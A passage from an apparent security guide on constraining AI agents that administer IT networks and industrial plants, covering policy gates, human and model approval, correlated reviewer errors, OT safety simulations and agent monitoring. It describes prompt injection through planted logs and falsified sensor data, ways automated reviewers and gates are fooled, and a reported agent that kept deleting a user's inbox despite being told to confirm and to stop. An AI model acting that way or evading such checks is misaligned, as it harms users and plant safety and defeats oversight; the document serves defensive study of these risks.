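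An attacker could still get the agent to isolate web servers. Suppose the company has ten and needs seven to handle its busiest hours. A limit of two isolations an hour sounds cautious, but in two hours it would let the agent isolate four servers and overload the rest. The company also needs a limit on how many can be offline at once:

10 − 7 = 3

To enforce this, the gate has to keep count across requests, which COBRA's checks don't do. Koutidis and colleagues' manager limits the number of actions in each cycle and imposes a waiting period before it repeats an action for the same rule and target, but neither caps the total number of machines offline. An attacker could also exploit such a cap by getting the agent to isolate three healthy servers. The gate would then stop the agent from isolating a server that is really compromised, so the security team needs its own way to isolate machines.

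The company can also make the action easier to reverse. Isolation could end after 30 minutes unless a person extends it, and a separate management connection could stay open so that staff can restore access sooner. But a compromised server would then go back online if nobody responded in time. Some actions, such as deleting files, can't be made reversible in this way, so the company might let the agent quarantine files but not delete them.

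| What the manipulated agent proposes | Closed list only | Closed list with the added limits |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command of the attacker's choosing | Refused | Refused |
| Isolate the payments database | Allowed | Refused, because the target is not permitted |
| Isolate a fourth web server while three are offline | Allowed | Refused, because too few would remain |
| Isolate one healthy web server after a genuine alert about it | Allowed | Allowed, but ends after 30 minutes unless a person extends it |

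### Permitted actions with false reasons

In the last case, the gate can verify that the agent is allowed to isolate the web server, but not that the server is compromised. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* makes the same distinction in its formal model, where the gate checks the effects it intercepts and not the intentions behind them. A gate can apply a rule such as "isolate compromised servers" only if software can determine which servers are compromised.

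The gate can sometimes check the facts behind an action, for example by requiring a matching record from a sensor whose data outsiders cannot alter. *ConfGuard* (2026), a gate for industrial maintenance, compares proposed values with a physical model of the equipment, which can expose a false value that a check of its origin would miss. These checks work only for facts that someone anticipated and can measure independently. A gate that only confirmed that a fault existed would still have allowed the harmful repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments.

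Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that checking each request does not establish whether a branch's condition is true. If the user's permission depends on a condition that only untrusted content can establish, COBRA asks the user before it starts. That works for questions the user can answer in advance, but nobody can know whether next week's alert will come from a compromised server, so a person would have to examine the evidence when it arrives.

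## Deciding which actions need approval, and from whom

A gate that cannot verify the reason for an action can hold the action until someone approves it. The operator must then decide which actions to hold, who may approve them and what evidence the approver will see. Organisations already have similar rules for human administrators, because one dishonest or mistaken administrator can do great damage alone.

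### What a second approver adds

The strictest form of separation of duties is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve the same action. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this for computer systems in 1975 and compared it to a lock with two keys. They wrote that once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

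The NIST control in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires two people to approve whichever privileged commands the organisation selects, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A related control, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, also requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. By the same logic, an agent that manages accounts should not manage the logs that record its changes.

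These rules assume that the two reviewers fail independently. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* explains that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. But an attacker who manipulates an agent does not need anyone to collude, because the same false log entry may convince two honest reviewers to approve a harmful change.

The rules also depend on reviewers having trustworthy information and enough time. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

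### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve actions where an error would do serious harm, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. An organisation might apply this advice as follows.

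| Action | Damage if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: block one outside address for an hour | Small | Yes, and it expires anyway | Policy gate only |
| Network: change the routing for a whole site | Large | Yes, if they can still connect | One network engineer |
| SOC: isolate one employee's laptop | Moderate | Yes | Policy gate for the first 30 minutes, then an analyst |
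| SOC: disable every administrator's account | Large | Slowly | Two people |
| Logs: search firewall events | Small | Nothing to undo | Policy gate only |
| Logs: stop recording firewall events | Large | The setting, but not the missing entries | Two people |
| Logs: delete audit records | Large | No | Two people whose own actions are not in the records |

Restoring a setting does not always undo the harm. Staff can close a firewall port in seconds, but they cannot recall data that an intruder copied while it was open. The laptop row uses the same 30-minute limit as the earlier web-server example, so the agent can act before an analyst is available.

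Likelihood depends on the job as well as the action. A routing change deserves closer review if the agent has read text from outsiders in the same session, since someone may have used that text to manipulate the agent. Thresholds also have to account for the combined effects of multiple actions, as the limit on isolated web servers did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

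### Why the operator sets the threshold

An agent told to ask before doing anything risky must judge the risk itself, after reading any text an attacker has planted. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

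The agent's training is another reason to have a separate reviewer approve its actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI assigned approvals in its coding agent, Codex, to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI optimises the working agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

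The operator should put the approval threshold in software that the agent cannot change. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the example of a managed network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An agent can still usefully flag its own doubts, provided that it can add approval steps but not remove them.

### How carefully people review requests

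People who face many approval requests stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. Codex's reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches bad requests.

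Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in a test environment where their own systems were not at risk, so an administrator might do better on a live network. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most of these prompts with automated review.

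In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, the requests that matter most for an AI administrator.

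Reading a request carefully may not help if it omits what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a person who approves a short command to run a script also approves everything inside the script.

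*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a person more approval requests can make a system less safe, because each one uses up some of their attention. An attacker might exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. When a model handled eight safe actions and referred the other ten to participants, they approved 46% of the excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, but mostly chose to be asked, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions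 they were asked about. The session was too short to show much about fatigue, and some excessive actions looked helpful, but the results suggest that people can approve the wrong actions even before they tire.

The content of the request may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users presumably reject some plans over style or preference, but a plan at least lets them check whether the agent's purpose fits the task.

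### What changes when a model reviews

In Anthropic's test, the model reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did not get worse over a session. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that automated review cut stops for human approval roughly 200-fold. In their illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

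Clearly dangerous commands are easier to catch than ordinary actions on the wrong target, which an attack on an AI administrator may propose. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included tasks such as restarting services, cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope.

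Most of these errors occurred because the reviewers had not been shown the relevant rule. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and component. With that sentence added, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test. They also refused fewer legitimate actions.

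Stronger reviewing models did not reliably reduce misses. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code, and they fell for Claude Code only because the stronger model declined to answer many requests, which the product treats as refusals. An operator who can state the scope of a job should therefore do so before paying for a better reviewer. Stating the scope may help less against an attacker, since the out-of-scope actions in this study were the agents' own mistakes.

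Attackers can also mislead the reviewer about what the user authorised. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a class of privilege escalation in six coding-agent products. Three of the products offer automated permission review, which did not stop the escalation in any of them.

Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that its automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic describes automated review as suitable where there would otherwise be no review, or where careful human review isn't worth the effort. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

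### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, they both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1% of bad requests. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

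Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations between the errors of models that judged which of two answers was better. Among ten judges built from smaller models, the average correlation was 0.21, which would put the joint miss rate at about 2.9%. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which would put the joint miss rate at about 6%, six times the rate for independent reviewers. These percentages are only illustrations, because judging answers is a different task from approving administrative actions.

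Buying the reviewers from different suppliers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models as they judged true and false claims. With one method of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

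None of these measurements involved an attacker. Planted evidence can raise both the correlation between reviewers' errors and each reviewer's own miss rate. If a convincing false diagnosis fools each reviewer 60% of the time, even two independent reviewers would both approve 36% of the resulting requests, and two who always err together would approve 60%. Corrupted evidence can mislead both people and software. In a power grid, for example, both may rely on the same false measurements.

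A second reviewer can also be too weak to make much difference. In one test, Anthropic's testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the model reviewer had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain was small because the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands overall, even though their errors were close to independent of the model's.

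### Using agreement among agents

Shared errors also weaken multi-agent approval, which the Australian Signals Directorate suggests for moderate-stakes actions. Suppose an agent proposes isolating a web server because a planted log entry lists it as the source of suspicious traffic. Three other agents review the proposal, and each misses 10% of bad requests. If their errors were independent, all three would approve one bad request in 1,000. If they all relied only on the planted entry, they could approve as many as one in ten, or more if the entry was especially persuasive.

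*Schneider on Security* describes the same weakness in older systems that run several copies of a program and rely on their agreement. Physically separate machines tend to break down independently, but an attack that compromises one copy would probably work on the others.

The reviewers therefore need different evidence more than different models. One could check the proposal against sensor records that outsiders cannot write to, and another could check it against the maintenance schedule. Software outside the agent should fetch this evidence, because a manipulated agent could select or summarise it misleadingly. The directorate recommends confirming critical outputs against multiple sources, and an organisation should apply that advice to every approval that relies on agents agreeing. If the only source is one that outsiders can write to, agreement among agents is not a sound reason to approve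 even a moderate-stakes action.

Human approvers need the same separation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person "can independently see into the loop". A request to isolate the web server should include the server's name, the services that would stop, the steps to reverse the change, and a link to the original sensor record. The planted entry that deceived the agent may also deceive a careful approver who sees only the agent's summary of the log.

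## Limiting agents that affect physical processes

Holding an action for approval works when the action can wait. An office network can usually tolerate a ten-minute delay, but a tank that is filling may overflow in that time. In operational technology (OT), a wrong, late or missing action can injure people, so an organisation can't simply copy the limits it uses for agents on its IT network.

### How OT differs from IT

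When staff suspect an attacker has taken over an office computer, they often isolate it first and investigate afterwards. But isolating the controller of a water-treatment pump could cut off the water supply, or leave the pump running with nobody able to adjust it remotely. Plant engineers therefore prioritize physical safety and continuous operation.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency published with eight partner agencies, points out that many plants rely on older equipment with limited computing and no standard data formats. An old controller may execute any correctly formatted command that reaches it. It can't check an agent's short-lived credential, so the organisation has to put that check in a gateway and block every other route to the controller. The gateway must also be fast enough for processes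 with strict timing requirements.

Staff cannot reverse a chemical release the way they can restore a deleted account. Even a setting that is easy to change back can do permanent harm. For example, turning off a heater does not save a batch that has already overheated.

Stopping the agent may be unsafe. Suppose an agent opens a valve to fill a tank and plans to close it when the tank is 80% full. If someone revokes the agent's credentials before then, the valve stays open. A conventional controller or a person has to take over, and a person needs to know what state the plant is in. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need to take over.

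### The joint guidance on AI in OT

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn how AI could affect the plant, train staff, and agree who is responsible for the system throughout its life.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Ask whether an established technology would do the job, then examine data security, suppliers and integration.
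3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Assign responsibilities, test the system away from production first, and keep validating it afterwards.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Monitor the AI, keep people involved in decisions, and prepare for its failure.

The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments." The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, not cybersecurity. The guidance is voluntary, and its wording is not an absolute ban. It also allows for language models elsewhere, typically on business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

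The agencies tell organisations to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put those through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it updates control logic, the agencies want organisations to use safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety.

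An AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, so every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. The organisation should set thresholds for switching back, and its safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The guidance does not draw a precise line between safety and operating decisions. Setting a machine's speed sounds like an operating decision, but it becomes a safety decision when someone is reaching into the machine.

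### Current deployments

Most uses that organisations have described keep AI in an advisory role. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use it to prioritise maintenance and forecast demand. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, which holds back wider use. The U.S. Department of Energy funds C2E2, a project in which language models help grid security operators locate attacks. The department reports 95% accuracy, and the next phase will study hallucinations, because a fabricated answer could hide a real attack or indicate one that isn't happening.

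After its Borouge pilot, Honeywell (2026) gave software more authority by introducing Experion Cognition, a product that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations. The company planned to sell it from the third quarter of 2026. Honeywell does not say whether the pilot or the product uses a language model.

Researchers rarely let a language model control a process directly by reading its state and adjusting it continuously. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) finds that such direct control carries no guarantees. It favors letting the model adjust, within explicit bounds, the parameters of a controller that engineers have already certified. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes the model as a planner with no authority to execute its plans. It adds that researchers rarely check such plans against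 how the plant would respond.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes one exception, a system in which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine. Its architecture has no safety check between the model and the controller, although its designers noted that they could add one.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped develop it. Users can change one component, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement includes no test results. The experiments below all used simulations or written test cases.

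### Commands that are safe only in some states

A command's wording may not reveal whether it is safe. Taukoor and colleagues give the example of setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute. This is acceptable while a light curtain, a sensor that projects a protective beam, is clear, but the machine must not run when something interrupts the beam.

A filter that reads only the command receives identical text in both situations. If it allows the command with probability q, it is right about the clear beam with probability q and right about the interrupted beam with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers out of two is therefore

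q + (1 − q) = 1

A better model cannot improve on this because the necessary information is missing. A manipulated agent could do harm by issuing an ordinary command at the wrong moment.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four small open models on 15 such pairs. None could reliably tell the two situations apart without the machine's state, even when given the safety rules. Given both, the models judged 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs correctly. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so this was not an independent test of the program's safety.

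Overall accuracy was misleading. One model refused every command when given only the text, but scored 66% because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. Anyone buying a filter for industrial commands should ask for results on matched pairs and check that the filter receives the machine's current state from a source an attacker cannot alter.

### A simulated nuclear control room

Even a team of agents that can see the plant's state may act unsafely under pressure from an attacker. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated nuclear power plant. In each run, one language model played five agents that shared the work of the control room. A senior operator had final command, two others ran the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator carried out low-impact tasks, and a safety adviser reviewed decisions.

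The simulator tracked 14 measurements, such as pressure and temperature, and calculated the status of six critical safety functions from the plant's condition. These included controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and containing radioactivity. A run ended as soon as the plant lost any of the six, so the main result did not depend on a language model to classify harm.

The attacker could send messages as an outsider, as a supposed insider, or through a compromised supplier or auxiliary agent. Each session allowed up to ten messages, with feedback after each one. The attacker could not operate the plant or write to the agents' internal message system. Software outside the models classified every action by type, target and the state of the plant, and always blocked attempts to bypass a safety system. Higher-impact actions also needed approval from a simple program that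 stood in for a human.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. In a second, an attacking model generated new messages for each session against two of those models, with 574 valid sessions per model.

| Model playing the operators | Safety function lost, recorded attacks | Safety function lost, new attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
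| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest loss rate against recorded attacks but did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new ones. A buyer who looked only at results against recorded attacks could therefore choose the wrong model. The two experiments used different mixes of sessions, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of adapting an attack.

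Fifty of the 149 recorded sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, might therefore stop many attacks. If the four models' failures were completely independent, the share of sessions defeating at least one would be

1 − (0.886 × 0.913 × 0.879 × 0.886) ≈ 0.37

or about 55 sessions, close to the 50 observed. This looks more promising than the correlated errors that other researchers found among reviewing models. But each model faced each session once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and nobody had designed the messages to defeat all four models together. Lee and colleagues call their panel result an upper bound.

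A panel whose members can each veto an action could also be dangerous in a plant. In one test scenario, the reactor leaks coolant and the operators are supposed to authorise emergency injection. An attacker could block this necessary action by misleading only one member of the panel.

Additional defences affected the two models differently. Turning on all ten optional safeguards reduced the loss rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%, while the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 36.4% to 38.5%. With those safeguards on and the plant starting in a steady state, adding the safety adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each of these settings had only about 72 sessions per model, so the rise for Claude Haiku 4.5 may be due to chance, but the fall for GPT-5.4 mini probably isn't. In the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved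 many requests that the GPT-based adviser vetoed.

These percentages come from an abstract, text-based simulator that does not reproduce reactor physics in detail, so they are not estimates of how often a real plant would have an accident. Lee and colleagues ran each model with one random seed, used two of the four available starting scenarios and included no human operators. They also published no loss rate for runs without an attacker, so it is harder to separate the effect of the attacks from the agents' ordinary mistakes. The study is better evidence that a team of agents can fail together than of how often this would happen.

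### Simulating an action before allowing it

A gate can use physics to check an action without relying on the agents' judgement. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes one for electricity grids. The agent must choose from a short list of commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' load, or do nothing. The gate then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the command names real equipment and contains valid numbers.
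2. It applies the command to a digital twin, a software model of the grid in its current state.
3. It calculates how power would flow afterwards.
4. It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, lines and generators stay within their limits, and the amount of disconnected load stays within its allowance.

In symbols, the gate releases action a if the command is well formed and

f(x, a) ∈ S

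where x is the estimated state of the grid, f calculates the state after the action, and S is the set of states that satisfy the safety limits. If an action fails, the gate does nothing to the grid, lists the broken limits and passes the case to a person or a separately certified controller. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can't send the command directly.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard model of a small grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. In place of a manipulated agent, Rafy used a program that picked actions at random, with an 84% chance of picking an unsafe one. It proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. A check of the command's format let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through.

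The zero mainly confirms that the software followed its own rules, because the same grid model decided which actions were unsafe and which ones the gate should block. Rafy says so, and treats another experiment, in which the real grid differed from the gate's model, as the main test of robustness. The gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions when actual loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the lines' real capacity was 20% below the recorded figure.

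Load errors did less damage than capacity errors because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the capacity errors all made the grid look safer than it was. TwinGridShield also checks only one action at a time and does not calculate voltages, so it can miss a harmful sequence of actions or a voltage problem.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

Rafy's design relies on the measurements that reach the gate being accurate. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker has falsified them. If the agent and the gate both use the same false measurements, the agent can mistake a dangerous action for a safe one and propose it, and the gate will approve it. Their agreement then adds no assurance that the action is safe, as with reviewers who all read the same planted log entry.

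Xia simulated a local distribution grid with 26 solar installations. The requests were to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The voltage limit was 5% above nominal. Xia kept a hidden model of the true grid, while the gate used an estimate based on sensors, forecasts, equipment records and data reported by the solar installations. The attacker could falsify the solar data. The estimate relied on these data so heavily that standard tests for bad measurements barely registered the false values.

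Xia then designed a gate that asks for evidence from a separate source. It reads four customer electricity meters in the places where the action should raise the voltage most, and adds the predicted rise to each reading:

y + Δv ≤ V

Here y is the meter reading, Δv the predicted rise and V the voltage limit. If all four pass, the gate can allow a quarter or half of the requested change and check that the voltage responds as predicted before approving the rest.

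| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grid model with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The refusal rates are high because Xia chose requests close to the limit. Every safe request would have brought the voltage to within 1% of the limit, so the 1% margin ruled them all out. The independent check almost never refuses requests further from the limit. An operator could therefore use the check only for requests close to the limit, although reading the meters on demand takes minutes.

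How the gate uses the independent readings also matters. When Xia added the same meter readings to the ordinary estimate, the false solar data largely outweighed them. At matched refusal rates, this combined estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct meter check. Asking the solar installations for their data again helped little, because the attacker could repeat the false values.

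Xia then tailored attacks to each gate. The attacks initially got 87% of unsafe requests past the independent check, because the check still used the solar data to predict the voltage rise. After Xia changed it to use the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20%. Tailored attacks got 78% past the augmented estimate. The independent check is therefore much better than the alternatives but not a guarantee, and a stronger attacker might get more requests past it than Xia did.

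Honest mistakes in the grid's records can also undermine the check. Some records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, one of the three circuits that carry the grid's alternating current. In these cases, the standard gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The independent gate used separate meters but interpreted their readings with the same faulty records.

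Real language models did better than Xia expected. Xia let Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 check the meters but did not require it. None of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests with falsified solar data caused a voltage violation. After the attacker also planted a note discouraging verification, Haiku approved two unsafe requests and Sonnet approved one. The independent gate blocked all three.

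In another test, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. They used it in 93% and 100% of cases, respectively, and making it mandatory did not reduce violations for them. A simple script that never used the gate, which is a better comparison for a fully manipulated agent, caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was mandatory. The mandatory gate also blocked all of the script's safe requests, because the script never requested the required approval.

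### One grid action through both checks

Suppose an agent proposes that a group of solar plants export another 2 MW. The line serving them currently carries 7 MW and has a recorded capacity of 10 MW. For simplicity, assume all the extra power will travel along that line. The voltage limit is 1.050 (5% above nominal), and the action should raise the voltage by 0.015.

| Check | Calculation | Decision |
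|---|---|---|
| TwinGridShield's line limit | 7 + 2 = 9 MW, below 10 MW | Allow |
| A similar gate that checks estimated voltage | 1.030 + 0.015 = 1.045, below 1.050 | Allow |
| Xia's independent meter check | 1.041 + 0.015 = 1.056, above 1.050 | Refuse |

The numbers are invented. An attacker has falsified the solar data, so the estimated voltage is 1.030 when the true value is 1.040. The action would raise the true voltage to 1.055, which exceeds the limit. The meter reads slightly high, at 1.041, but it is accurate enough to reveal the problem.

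If the data are genuine but the line can really carry only 8 MW, TwinGridShield would still allow the action, and 9 MW would overload the line. Xia's voltage check would not detect this either, because it does not measure line capacity. The operator would need an accurate equipment record or an independent measurement of the line's loading or temperature.

### What still works if the agent is fully manipulated

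The safest assumption is that an attacker can choose everything the agent sends. Network segmentation, one-way links and independent safety systems can still limit the damage if the agent cannot reconfigure them.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the connections between them. An agent cannot send commands to a controller if its zone has no route to that controller. If the network allows the agent to send pump settings, however, the agent can send harmful settings over the same route as legitimate ones. An agent that administers the firewall between the zones may be able to remove those restrictions.

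CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to the plant. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging area. If a link's hardware can only transmit outwards, no command can return through it, whatever the agent does. Such a link doesn't protect a plant that has another connection, such as a supplier's remote access. It also can't stop the agent from giving an operator false advice or leaking the plant data it receives.

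One-way links suit agents that forecast or give maintenance advice. If an agent has to adjust a process, the organisation must either open a narrow inbound connection or have a person enter the change.

An independent safety system monitors the process and moves it to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, a separate switch could cut power to a heater at 90°C even if the agent kept requesting more heat. This works regardless of the agent's behaviour if the system has its own sensor, logic and means of cutting the power, and the agent cannot change any of them. If the switch used the same sensor as the agent's gate, one false reading could make both fail.

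| Control | What it guarantees against a manipulated agent | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | No direct commands to equipment outside its permitted routes | Send harmful commands along a permitted route |
| One-way link out of the plant | No commands back through that link | Mislead staff or leak exported data |
| Independent safety system | A response to the hazards it was built to detect | Cause other damage or force repeated shutdowns |

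These guarantees depend on correct installation and maintenance. Taukoor and colleagues assume that controllers and hardware interlocks work as specified, but attackers have targeted protective equipment. *PLCBench* (2026) cites Triton among past incidents showing that compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations. An organisation should therefore deny the agent access to the safety system's settings and to the computers and accounts that engineers use to change them.

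A safety system may protect people but still let an attacker disrupt the service by repeatedly pushing a process past its limits, which forces a shutdown each time. Some processes also have no state that is safe for long. A heater may be safe within seconds of losing power, but a reactor still needs cooling after it stops. A reactor plant therefore needs conventional control or trained staff to keep the cooling running without the agent.

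## Monitoring an agent with legitimate access

A manipulated agent can still cause harm with the permissions its job requires, for example by restarting a healthy server or opening the wrong port. Permission checks allow these actions, so the organisation needs another way to notice them. Security teams have long had the same problem with employees who misuse valid logins and permissions.

### How monitoring works for people

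Monitoring software learns a baseline of each person's normal behaviour and raises an alert when the person departs from it. An analyst then investigates.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built such baselines for a simulated technology company with 200 staff. For the first 12 hours, the software learned which systems each person, device and service normally used, and how heavily. It then flagged pairings it had not recorded before, such as an employee and an unfamiliar database, and volumes of use far from the average.

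An alert shows only that something unusual happened. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark of invented insider cases, includes an employee whose login looks odd because a caller has deceived them. Eight of the ten language models tested cited that login as suspicious. It was unusual, but the employee was the victim. A manipulated agent is in a similar position, so an investigation that stops at the agent will miss the attacker.

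### Baselines for agents

A payroll clerk does much the same work every month, but an agent that repairs faults may use a system for the first time because that system has just broken. Its legitimate work can therefore look abnormal.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns each agent run into a graph of its steps, tool calls and data flows. The software learns only from harmless runs, then flags any run that differs too much from all of them. With 150 separate profiles of normal work, it caught 94.8% of abnormal runs, compared with 65.6% with a single profile at the same false-alarm rate. An organisation should therefore keep a separate baseline for each kind of job, which is easier if it runs several narrow agents.

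Some signals that expose people don't apply to agents. In Canale's simulation, these included using production tools at night and logging in from two places too far apart to travel between, but an agent works all night and doesn't travel. An agent's constant activity quickly supplies data for a baseline, but it also gives an attacker more opportunities per hour, so alerts have to be fast. Canale found that checking events in hourly batches, instead of as they arrived, didn't reduce one detector's accuracy but raised its median delay from three seconds to 39 minutes.

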